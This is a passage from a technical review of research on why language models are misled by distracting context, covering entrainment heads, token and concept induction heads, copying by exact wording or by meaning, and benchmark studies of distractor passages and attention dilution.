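Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind the effect. Ablating heads one at a time can miss heads that work together, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. They used a method called differentiable masking, which searches for a whole set of heads at once:

1. Each head gets a switch that can set its output to zero, and an adjustable number that determines how likely the switch is to be off.
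2. The model runs on prompts with a distracting context while the switches are set at random according to these numbers.
3. A loss function measures how well the distracting word does against the right answer and adds a penalty for switching heads off.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. The model's own weights stay fixed.

A switch that is either on or off has no gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation of it in step 4. In simplified notation, the loss is

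loss = logit(distracting word) − logit(right answer) + λ · (average probability that a head is off)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers ran a separate search for each relation in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the result on prompts they had not used in the search. They found between 30 and 110 heads per relation, or roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the total.

They found 36 heads for the relation between countries and capitals. In the intact model, the context moved the distracting capital from an average rank of 1,757 in the vocabulary to 38. With the 36 heads ablated, its average rank was 1,290. The ablation had little effect on the model's performance on other tasks. Its average on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.3 to 55.5 per cent.

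These heads therefore cause much of the rise in the distracting word's logit. But the right answer already had an average rank of 1.00 before the ablation, so the test on capitals had practically no wrong answers to correct. The loss used to search for the heads also rewards any change that helps the right answer, even one unrelated to entrainment. With the heads ablated, the right capital led by 13.2 logits, compared with 10.8 in the intact model with no context, so the ablation evidently does more than cancel the context's effect.

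One of their examples shows that the same heads also promote words that are associated with the context but do not appear in the prompt. The context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second among the possible next tokens and "Moscow" fourth. Ablating the heads moved them to 53rd and 68th.

### Entrainment over whole sentences

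Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a whole sentence from the context becomes more likely as an answer. They measured the average change in log-probability over its tokens:

sentence entrainment = average over i of [ log P(c_i | context, question, c_1 … c_(i−1)) − log P(c_i | question, c_1 … c_(i−1)) ]

Here c_i is the i-th token of the context sentence. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable. The effect appeared across 26 models and with statements of opinion. It was mostly smaller in larger models. For example, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest.

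This measure does not isolate the effect of a word's presence in the context, because an induction head could supply every token after the first, as in the needle test. Liu and Chu's result shows that models tend to repeat sentences from the prompt, but induction could account for much of this repetition.

They also had the models answer freely, and here the context did change answers. Adding a true statement about another subject to the prompt lowered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4 to 44.7 per cent correct, but the instruction-tuned version only from 79.2 to 73.0. Any response without the right answer counted as an error, so these figures don't show how often the model gave the name from the context.

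To see whether entrainment caused the errors, Liu and Chu searched for heads separately in 16 relations. They also defined a set of shared heads, which were those found in at least eight of the 16 searches and made up 2 to 4 per cent of each model's heads. The averages over the six models were:

| Heads ablated | Sentence entrainment | Change in accuracy without context | Change in accuracy with context |
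|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads, same number as shared | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Heads found for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

In this test, the context lowered average accuracy from 77.5 to 60.7 per cent. Ablating the heads found for each relation removed almost all the entrainment but recovered only 1.4 of the 16.8 points lost, possibly in part because it also damaged the models' ability to answer without any context. Results also varied widely between models. The base version of Gemma-2-9B accounted for more than half of the loss and barely recovered. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8 to 77.7 per cent with the context and returned to 82.2 with the shared heads ablated, so in that model these heads could explain most of the errors the context added.

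### Shared heads or separate heads for each relation

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to each relation, because their search found a different set for each one. But when they repeated the search for capitals five times, the sets also differed. Any two runs had in common between 32 and 55 per cent of the heads that either found. Chance would give at most about 5 per cent, so the searches were finding something real. Still, finding different sets for two relations is weak evidence that the relations use different heads.

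They also tried ablating the 36 heads for capitals on other relations. For a country's largest city, this raised the right answer's lead from 8.7 to 13.3, almost exactly as much as ablating the heads found for that relation. For company headquarters, it raised the lead from 3.9 to 6.8, while ablating the relation's own heads raised it to 14.7.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) examined this partial transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted 19 relations into four families, such as parts and wholes. They selected 80 heads for each relation and one set of 80 from a search over all the relations together. To score each set, they divided the lead that the right answer regained under ablation by the lead it had lost to the distracting context. The heads from the joint search averaged 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads chosen for the particular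 relation.

On average, each of the 19 separate sets shared 33 heads with the 80 from the joint search, compared with about six expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one separate set, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them between them. Ablating heads that turned up in many of the separate searches had a large effect, while ablating those that turned up rarely had almost none.

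The heads were still partly specific to the relation they were found for. Ablating heads found for the same relation raised the right answer's lead by 4.7 logits on average, compared with 3.2 for heads from another relation in the same family and 2.8 for heads from a different family. Results were similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that each search finds a mixture of heads that serve many relations and heads that matter mainly for one. This explanation fits the evidence better than a separate set of heads for every relation.

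Scores above 1 mean that ablation gave the right answer a larger lead than it had without the distracting context. Zheng and Shi therefore tried a gentler test, replacing the heads' outputs at the final position with their outputs from the prompt without the context. This recovered 60 per cent of the lost lead, which is probably a better estimate of how much of the context's effect passes through these heads.

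Every distracting context in the study used the same sentence frame as the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". An induction head would promote "Tokyo" here, and it would promote the answer given in the context for any other relation too. Some of the shared heads may therefore be induction heads. A researcher could test this by measuring the heads' prefix-matching scores and by ablating the heads on prompts where the context is a single random word.

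### Why the right answer also loses support

Promoting a distracting word lowers the right answer's probability but doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word lowered that logit by 1.2 on average. *The Intrusion Pathway* traces part of such drops to what the researchers call intrusion heads. Without a context, these heads attend to the question and to the marker at the start of the text. When Kukreja and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, some of that attention moved to the sentence. The heads then added more support for its words and less for the right answer, mainly because they were carrying less information from the question.

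This could matter for the Halden prompt even if being in the context raises "Peter" and "Maria" equally. A head that carries less information about "Halden" to the final position would weaken the connection to the gold passage. But the measurements cover only each head's direct contribution to the logits, and the irrelevant sentences did not contain a competing answer.

A remedy for entrainment must also leave the model able to use the gold passage. When the researchers reset all the attention heads in the middle layers to the outputs they had without the context, the right answer regained 41 to 90 per cent of the logit it had lost to irrelevant text. But the same change removed 45 to 87 per cent of the benefit from a context that stated the answer. Blocking about ten selected heads from attending to the context worked better, recovering 57 per cent of the accuracy lost on four tasks and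 largely preserving the benefit of helpful contexts.

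## Whether the match must be word for word

Suppose the distractor passage in the Halden example read "In charge of Holm these days: Peter Lang" instead of "The director of the Holm Institute is Peter Lang". The fact would be the same, but the words directly before "Peter" would no longer match the end of the prompt. If copying depends on identical tokens, this change should remove the wrong answer. If attention heads also match and copy by meaning, the model could still answer "Peter Lang", because "in charge of" means much the same as "director". But the error could also survive on the entrainment account, because "Peter" is still in the prompt, so a surviving error would not prove that heads match by meaning.

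How the model finds the place to copy from is a separate question from what it copies there. It could find the place through identical words or through words with a similar meaning, and it could copy the exact tokens of the name or a representation of the person that later layers turn back into a name. One step could be word for word without the other. For example, a head might find the distractor passage through the exact words "Institute is" and carry over a representation of Peter Lang, or find it through "in charge of" and carry over only the token "Peter".

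Most of the evidence concerns what the model copies, and it comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) and *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The main evidence on how the model finds the place to copy from comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026).

### Token heads and concept heads

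A model can copy "windowpane" one token at a time (it may be split into "window", "p" and "ane"), or it can copy the meaning of the whole word and then spell it out. Feucht and colleagues found attention heads that do each in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, here "window". Concept induction heads attend to the word's last token, "ane", where the model is more likely to hold information about the whole word.

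They identified concept induction heads by activation patching:

1. The first prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. After a line break, it repeats the random tokens and gives the first token of the name.
2. The second prompt is the same, except that different random tokens replace everything before the line break. It therefore has nothing to copy the rest of the name from.
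3. The researchers take one head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the name begins again, and patch it into the same position in the second prompt.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of the name's second token, which the model predicts one position later.

A head that carries only the next token has no reason to raise the one after it. The concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names:

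concept copying score of head h = average over names of [ P(second token, with h patched) − P(second token, without patching) ]

The token copying score replaces the names with random tokens and measures the increase for the first token instead:

token copying score of head h = average over random sequences of [ P(first token, with h patched) − P(first token, without patching) ]

A head could raise the second token by copying any list of tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check this, the researchers measured the increase for the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third as large as with names. The two copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models, so few heads are important for both kinds of copying.

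The scores measure what a head contributes, not where it attends. In Llama-2-7b, heads with higher token copying scores tended to attend more to the next token (a correlation of 0.63), and heads with higher concept copying scores tended to attend more to the end of the word (0.44). Both correlations are moderate, and some heads did both. In the Halden prompt, a token induction head that copies from the distractor passage should attend to "Peter", while a concept induction head should attend to "Lang". A researcher who measured attention only at "Peter" could miss a head that supplies the wrong name.

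### Removing one set of heads

Feucht and colleagues then tested what the models need each set of heads for. In their vocabulary-list task, the prompt gives ten numbered words, such as French nouns, followed by a numbered list of English translations that stops after "10." The model must translate the tenth word. Other versions ask for a synonym, an antonym or a capitalised form, and two versions ask for an exact copy, one of English words and one of random tokens. The researchers ran 1,024 prompts per version and ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

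| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

Either set of heads alone could copy an English word. If the same is true of names, ablating the token induction heads might not change the answer "Peter Lang" even if those heads helped produce it.

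The separation was less clear in other cases. Ablating concept induction heads did less damage to translation when the words were single tokens, so token induction heads may help with the meaning of such words. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept induction heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token induction heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not have fully separated.

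The models also began to paraphrase when the researchers ablated 32 token induction heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it reordered the rest while keeping most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as one equivalent line. Other paraphrases were less accurate. OLMo-2-7b wrote about rereading the lines themselves instead of the comments on them, and Pythia-6.9b added that it agreed with the comments. These are individual examples, and the researchers do not count how often each kind of change occurred.

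Patching gives more direct evidence that concept induction heads carry meaning. The researchers took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child", so the heads evidently carried the concept without determining the output language. The effect was strongest when the researchers patched 80 heads.

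None of this shows that the model can find the place to copy from by meaning. In the vocabulary lists, "10." comes directly before both the word to translate and the missing translation, so an exact match can locate the word even when the model copies its meaning. The copying scores are also measured with identical random tokens before the name both times. Concept induction heads may therefore depend on a matching phrase too, and rewording the distractor passage could stop them from copying "Peter Lang". The paraphrases are weak evidence that an exact match isn't necessary. Once Llama-2-7b had departed from the original wording, its last few words often no longer matched the text exactly, yet it continued to follow the sentence.

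### Competition between the two kinds of copying

The vocabulary lists contain no distractor, so they don't show what happens when exact copying and copying by meaning favour different answers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where they might. One sentence introduces a technician as "he", another introduces a customer as "she", and the model must choose the technician's pronoun in a third. The researchers suggest that copying by meaning retrieves the technician together with his pronoun, while exact copying repeats the most recent pronoun.

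They searched for the heads behind each kind of copying with their own patching test, so these may not be the heads Feucht and colleagues found. Ablating the concept-copying heads reduced accuracy most in the small OLMo models. With 11 heads ablated, accuracy fell from 94 to 16 per cent in OLMo-2-1B and from 80 to 16 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 88 to 30 per cent with 29 heads ablated. Ablating the same number of random heads reduced accuracy by at most 7 points in these models. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, ablating the concept-copying heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

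Ablating token-copying heads lowered accuracy in four of the six models but raised it in the other two. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 46 to 90 per cent after one head was ablated, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48 to 76 per cent after 21 were ablated. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of copying compete, and that removing token copying lets the model choose the right pronoun. If a similar competition occurs between passages, token copying could favour "Peter" while the heads that copy by meaning favour "Maria".

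This evidence is limited because each ablation test used only 50 templated prompts, and the model chose among three pronouns instead of producing a name. The explanation also doesn't fit the researchers' example for the token-copying test. There, the technician's sentence comes last, so repeating the most recent pronoun would give the right answer. The example doesn't test a matching phrase either, because the word "that" comes before both the blank and the right pronoun, and matching it should help the model.

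### Copying the person but not the name

He and colleagues examined names more directly in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They placed the names of 100 well-known people in five templates. One template reads "Here is a fact: Orwell is my friend", followed by a prompt for the friend's name. Half the names were one token long and half were two.

To find the layers that do the copying, the researchers let the model use the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers and replaced it with an unrelated token elsewhere. The model never produced the right person when the window was in the first half of the network. In the second half, two separate groups of layers did produce the right person, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while layers around 24 contributed little. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time caused the most failures in the same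 two groups. The model therefore needs these layers to copy the name, and a wide enough window over them is nearly sufficient. This applies to the easier cases, because the window test used only one-token names in four of the templates and excluded prompts that had already failed when the surrounding words could not attend to the name.

The researchers then tested those surrounding words. They stopped every position except the last, where the model answers, from attending to the name. They set the blocked attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the lost attention could not move to other tokens, as it may have in Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment.

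Almost half the time, the model no longer gave the exact name but still referred to the right person, answering "George", for example, when the prompt said "Orwell". Information from the name could still reach the last position, and was apparently enough to identify the person but not always enough to reproduce the tokens. This resembles the paraphrasing in models without token induction heads, although He and colleagues studied whole layers and did not check which heads were involved. The model had also learned in training that Orwell's first name was George. It would have learned nothing about an invented person like Peter Lang, so it might fail differently.

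In two of the templates, the model often gave a wrong name or no name at all. One listed "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" and asked which item was a person's name, and the model answered "Mouse". In both, attention from the last position to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its earlier level, almost every answer again referred to the right person. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also recovered many exact answers.

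The researchers conclude that the words around the name usually guide later attention to it instead of storing it. When the last position could read those words but not the name, almost all the model's answers were wrong. Adding a true description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" made some answers correct, but a false description or the phrase "a human" barely helped.

### What this implies for a distractor passage

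The words around "Peter Lang" might guide attention to his name in the same way, making the wrong answer more likely. This is an inference, because none of the five templates contained a distractor passage or a second person's name.

Only words that come after a name can attend to it. In the gold passage, "has led the Halden Institute since 2019" follows "Maria Voss" and could direct attention to that name. In the distractor passage, only a full stop follows "Peter Lang". The final sentence, "The director of the Halden Institute is", comes after both names. If "director" and "Institute" in that sentence attend more to the distractor passage because it resembles the question, they could direct the last position's attention to "Peter" even if they don't store the name themselves. Rewording the distractor passage would remove this effect only if the effect depended on exact wording.

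Oskin tested prompts with competing passages, though with codes instead of people. He hid a sentence linking a key word to a seven-digit code in a text of about 32,000 tokens, sometimes with three other sentences in the same format. He then blocked Mistral-7B's access to the sentence with the right code until a chosen point in the question. With three competitors, the model gave the right code in 8 of 8 trials when it could access the sentence from the key word onwards. This fell to 3 of 8 when access began after the key word, just before the first digit. Without competitors, it gave the right code in 16 of 16 trials with the earlier access and 14 of 16 with the later. In a second set-up, it never gave the right code when access began after the key word, either with competitors (0 of 81) or without (0 of 28).

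The key word corresponds to "Halden" in the final sentence, so the model may have to make the connection to the right passage when it processes "Halden", several steps before it starts to answer. If so, "Halden" is a better place to look for the start of the error than the final "is", where most of the patching experiments are done.

### Finding the passage by wording or by meaning

Whether the reworded distractor passage misleads the model depends more on whether the match must be word for word than on how the model copies a name. Some evidence suggests that the match must be exact. In the repeated-name experiment by Boguraev and colleagues, the heads that responded to word order were ones that Feucht and colleagues had identified as important for copying.

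Oskin measured a similar preference in ordinary prose. He ran Mistral-7B on 100 extracts from novels and compared the attention each token received with the head's average attention at the same distance. A token received 1.7 times the average when only the token before it matched the current token, 3.8 times when the two tokens before it matched the current token and its predecessor, and 4.6 times when the match was three or more tokens long. In the Halden prompt, this would favour the distractor passage over a paraphrased gold passage, because "Institute is" already gives the distractor a two-token match. Even if the gold passage used the question's wording, its longer match, which includes "Halden", would bring it only about a fifth more attention than a two-token match.

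The same heads sometimes attended to an earlier position because of its content. Oskin studied 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching run of words. In about a tenth of the cases he examined, the heads found the right continuation and the rule did not. In nearly four-fifths of these, the words before the chosen occurrence did not match at all. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach" from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. The current word, "the", still matched, because Oskin considered only places where it did. He also selected cases where the heads departed from the longest match, which makes a low overlap likely. He did not ablate any heads.

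His tests with hidden codes separate wording from meaning more clearly. One kind of question used the key word itself, and the other described the thing without sharing any content word with the hidden sentence, as "the pet" might describe a cat. Three sentences in the same format gave other codes. The share of right answers was:

| Type of question and distance to the sentence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
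|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95.1% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Description, 3,000 tokens | 71.6% | 60.5% | 97.5% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63.0% | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Description, 32,000 tokens (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Exact word, same distances as the row above | 88.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |

These models can therefore find a passage by meaning over a short distance, even when similar passages compete with it, but they need a shared word over a long one. The prompts in the description rows included a worked example of the task. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B answered 8.6 per cent of descriptions correctly at 3,000 tokens, while the 70-billion-parameter model answered 81.5 per cent correctly.

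These figures measure how well a model finds the right passage, not how often a reworded distractor passage misleads it. If the same limits apply to distractors, rewording them should do least to prevent errors in short prompts and large models, where a model can still connect "in charge of" with "director". Exact wording is not always necessary, since a Russian translation of the misleading text made Pythia-12b give the wrong city.

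Models may also match by meaning in two steps, first turning the description into a word and then using that word to find the passage by an exact match. When Oskin had the models write down the name of the described thing before giving its code, right answers at the longest distances rose from 9 to 56 of 81 in Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 of 81 in Llama-3.1-8B.

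## Whether shared phrasing causes wrong answers in practice

Shared wording can lead a model to a passage, but we can't infer from this how often it causes wrong answers. A distractor passage that repeats the question's phrasing usually also shares the question's topic, may contain similar names, and makes the prompt longer. Any of these could cause errors even without the shared phrasing.

The problem is older than today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They changed some of the words in each question, turned the result into a statement with a fake answer, and added it to the end of the paragraph. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it switched to Jeff Dean after they added a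 sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with the most damaging of up to five versions of each added sentence, and to about 47 with a version chosen at random. The random version lowered human readers' F1 only from 92.6 to 89.2.

They also used a search program to assemble ten-word strings of gibberish that would mislead four of the systems. Average F1 fell from about 76 to 6.7 when the program could use words from the question, but only to 46.1 when it was limited to common English words. The question's words clearly mattered, even when they didn't form a sentence. But those words also indicate the question's topic, and the program could put them in any order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing.

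### Whether the gold passage shares the wording too

Jia and Liang modelled only the added sentence on the question and didn't change the rest of the paragraph. Many later tests use one template for both the gold passage and the distractors. In the Halden example, both passages would then read "The director of the ... Institute is ...", and only the institute's name would distinguish them. An error on such a prompt shows that the model failed to use the name. Since both passages match the question almost equally well, the error isn't evidence that the model chose a passage because its words matched the question better.

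The sharper test is to paraphrase the gold passage and keep the question's wording in the distractor, so that the wording favours the wrong answer. This test also needs a control prompt in which the distractor still names Peter Lang as director of the Holm Institute, but in different words. The topic, names and length stay nearly the same, so any difference in errors is due to the phrasing.

### Three hundred records in one format

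Ghaffari and colleagues tested the first design, in which the gold passage shares the format. Each prompt contained 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and the model had to give an answer and cite the record it came from. For the question "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", the gold record followed the template "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y". The other 299 records were of one of four kinds:

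- Unrelated: catalogue notes about unconnected objects.
- Same domain: facts from the same fictional world about other matters, such as battles and lineages.
- Same format: the gold record's template, filled in for a clearly different character.
- Near-alias: the same template, filled in for characters with the same surname, such as Robert and Renly Baratheon.

The researchers padded the distractor records to a fixed length and balanced the gold record's position, so neither length nor position can explain the differences between conditions. They measured name similarity as the share of three-letter sequences that two names have in common.

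| Distractor records | Name similarity | Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy (valid calls) | GPT-4.1, accuracy (valid calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.004 | 1.000 (51) | 1.000 (60) |
| Same domain | 0.005 | 1.000 (36) | 1.000 (60) |
| Same format | 0.010 | 0.889 (36) | 0.967 (60) |
| Near-alias | 0.317 | 1.000 (32) | 0.983 (60) |

In the researchers' data, a shared format with dissimilar names did more harm than similar names, and a shared topic did no measurable harm.

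Claude's score of 0.889 reflects only four wrong answers, and GPT-4.1's 0.967 only two. Claude's drop of 11.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2) was the only statistically significant contrast. About a third of the calls to Claude failed, mostly because of rate limits and timeouts, and the failed calls may have included harder cases. A third model, Gemma 3 (12B), scored about 0.85 with same-format records and 0.89 with near-alias ones, but its service rejected 96 per cent of the calls, leaving 14 to 22 answers per condition.

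The format alone also probably doesn't explain the errors. If it did, near-alias records should have caused about as many errors as same-format records, because they use the gold record's template too. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still helped the models pick out the right record, though they did not test this. The difference could also be due to chance. If the two conditions were equally hard for Claude, all four errors would fall among the same-format prompts about 7 per cent of the time.

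The same-format records also differ from the same-domain ones in that they both repeat the question's wording and name a castle, the kind of answer the question requires. A record such as "Winterfell is home to the Starks" would name a competing castle without repeating that wording, but the study didn't test such records. Answers also had to be in JSON, a structured data format, so the words just before the answer would normally be a field label rather than "castle is". This makes the test a poor approximation of a matching phrase in the strict sense.

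GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when its answer was wrong. Its few errors may therefore have come after it found the right record, although a correct citation doesn't prove that the answer came from that record. Claude cited the right record exactly as often as it answered correctly, which fits better with errors caused by choosing the wrong record.

### Biographies from the same templates

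Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with a similar design in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*. Every passage in their standard task is an invented biography built from uniform templates, with sentences such as "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." The model has to retrieve one fact about one person. These people were made up for the test, whereas Ghaffari and colleagues used well-known fictional characters, whose castles a model may remember from training.

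With 2,000 tokens of biographies, nearly all of the 18 models were close to perfect on nearly every task, so the shared template caused few errors when there were few distractors. Accuracy fell in longer prompts, and in one Qwen2.5-7B model it also fell as the researchers increased the density of distractors at a fixed length.

They then placed the gold biography among essays by the investor Paul Graham, which contain no rival biographies. On simple retrieval, the same Qwen model scored 7.9 per cent lower among biographies than among essays. The gap widened to 28.3 and 88.9 per cent on harder tasks that required retrieving several facts. Similar competitors therefore reduced accuracy beyond the effect of length. However, replacing biographies with essays removes the shared topic and the competing answers along with the template, so the 7.9 per cent gap doesn't show how much the template alone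 contributed.

### How the number of distractors enters

Ghaffari and colleagues tested GPT-4o on texts of different lengths, and all six of its errors were decoy values. It made no errors in ten trials with 100 sentences, and two in ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. But if the true error rate were the same at every length, all six errors would still fall in the three longer conditions about 15 per cent of the time. The test also included no decoys that lacked the shared phrasing, so it can't show that the phrasing made the decoys confusing.

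The researchers designed this test around their theorem on how high the gold item's attention score must be as distractors are added. The proof runs as follows:

1. The gold item has an attention score of at most γ. Each of N distractors has an independent score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. If the gold item's attention weight falls below a threshold ρ, the model is right no more than a share a₀ of the time, for example by guessing.
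3. A single distractor that scores above b = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ) is enough to push the gold item's weight below ρ. Here τ is the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly differences in score affect the weights.
4. The chance that one distractor stays below b is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all N do is that number to the power N.

This gives an upper limit on accuracy:

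accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

Suppose the model is always wrong unless at least half its attention is on the gold item. Then ρ is 0.5, a₀ is 0 and b equals γ. If the gold item scores three standard deviations above the average distractor, accuracy is at most 98.7 per cent with 10 distractors, 87 per cent with 100 and 26 per cent with 1,000. A fixed advantage eventually fails because each added distractor is another chance of a very high score. The advantage must therefore grow as σ√(2 log N), which is 2.1 standard deviations at 10 distractors and 3.7 at 1,000.

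GPT-4o's results do not follow this curve closely. Its accuracy levelled off at 80 per cent, and the researchers' best fit, which they describe as exploratory, puts the floor a₀ at 77.7 per cent. Guessing among several decoy values would give far less.

### Why passages from one template are not independent

The theorem treats every distractor as a separate random draw. That assumption suits passages with varied wording better than passages with the same phrasing. If a head raises a passage's score for containing "The director of the", it raises the score of every passage with those words by the same amount. Their scores then have a shared part from the template and an individual part from the names.

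If the gold passage uses the same template as the distractors, the shared part raises all their scores equally and softmax cancels it out. But when the gold passage is paraphrased, the shared part raises only the distractors' scores, which lowers the gold passage's weight even if there is just one distractor. The theorem omits this effect because it sets the distractors' average score to zero.

Adding distractors also has less effect when their scores are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. The part of the scores that differs between distractors then has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8)σ, or about 0.45σ. By the theorem's approximation, the highest of 1,000 scores would exceed their shared level by about 1.7σ instead of 3.7σ. For passages from one template, the theorem therefore overstates the harm from each additional passage and omits the harm that the template itself can do to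 a paraphrased gold passage.

Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions of normality and independence in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 unrelated sentences and recorded how much attention each sentence received from the final token. Statistical tests rejected normality in Gemma at every length and independence in both models with 100 sentences. The sentences shared no template, so same-template passages would probably depart further from independence.

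With 100 sentences, the highest distractor score averaged 3.02 standard deviations in Gemma and 2.96 in Llama. The theorem's value of 3.04 is close to both, but it comes from √(2 log N), an approximation for large N. The average maximum of 100 independent normal scores is about 2.5, so the match is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. With 50 sentences, Gemma's average was 4.18, far above the formula's 2.80. Gemma also answered all 30 of these prompts correctly, so its measurements don't show what its attention does during an error.

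### A test that asks the model to guess

Identical phrasing appears to have a large effect in one appendix experiment. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence containing a code, along with 50 distractor sentences. They varied how many of the distractors were decoys, which had the same phrasing but a different number. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 67 per cent with one decoy, and to 7 per cent with five.

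As they describe it, however, the decoys differed from the gold sentence only in the number, and the question simply asked for the code. Nothing in the prompt identified the right one. A model that picked at random among the matching sentences would be right once in k + 1 tries with k decoys, and Gemma's accuracy roughly follows that rule:

| Decoys | Gemma's accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
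| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Each figure for Gemma comes from 15 trials, so differences of this size are to be expected. The Halden prompt is different because the institute's name determines the answer. A closer comparison, from the same appendix, used distractors that gave codes in the same number format but under another label, such as "backup code". Gemma made no errors with up to 100 of them, so even a small model could use one distinguishing word to ignore many similar sentences.

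### Distractors from real search results

Search results are less uniform than these records, and they compete with the gold passage in several ways at once. Amiraz and colleagues measured how misleading a passage is by giving the model the question and that passage alone, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

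A score near 1 means the model almost always tries to answer from a passage that can't support an answer. Different models were misled by similar passages, and their scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.76. Passages that a search system ranked higher were more distracting on average, and adding a second model to improve the ranking made the top wrong results even more distracting.

The researchers then placed passages with scores above 0.8 next to the gold passage. Accuracy on real search questions fell by about 6 to 11 points in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 81.1 to 75.2 per cent. Passages with scores below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

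A shared topic alone seems to explain little of why models answer wrongly. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write four kinds of distractor, and those merely on a related topic were the least distracting. The other three kinds discussed the question hypothetically, denied a wrong answer, or suggested one while presenting it as uncertain. These passages often repeat the question's wording, but they also connect a wrong answer to the question. The researchers did not vary the wording separately, so either feature could explain why these passages were more distracting. Their accuracy figures also count answers copied from the distractor together with other wrong answers.

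In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the proportion of misleading passages, or hard distractors, in prompts of fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt also contained the gold passage and some harmless text. They found the hard distractors with BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and used another model to remove any that contained the answer. Most of the loss in accuracy typically came from the first small share of hard distractors. In one setting, the first 10 per cent of hard distractors caused 58 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss.

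Softmax can produce this pattern without any rare high score. In simplified form, Gao and colleagues derive

attention on gold passage ≈ (1/a) · 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

where p is the proportion of distractors that are hard, a is the attention that the distractors would draw relative to the gold passage if all were harmless, and b is the same quantity if all were hard. If hard distractors draw 55 times as much attention as harmless ones, making just 10 per cent of the distractors hard removes 84 per cent of the gold passage's attention. Adding more has less effect because there is little attention left to lose. The same formula suggests that removing half the hard distractors from a prompt full of them would help very little.

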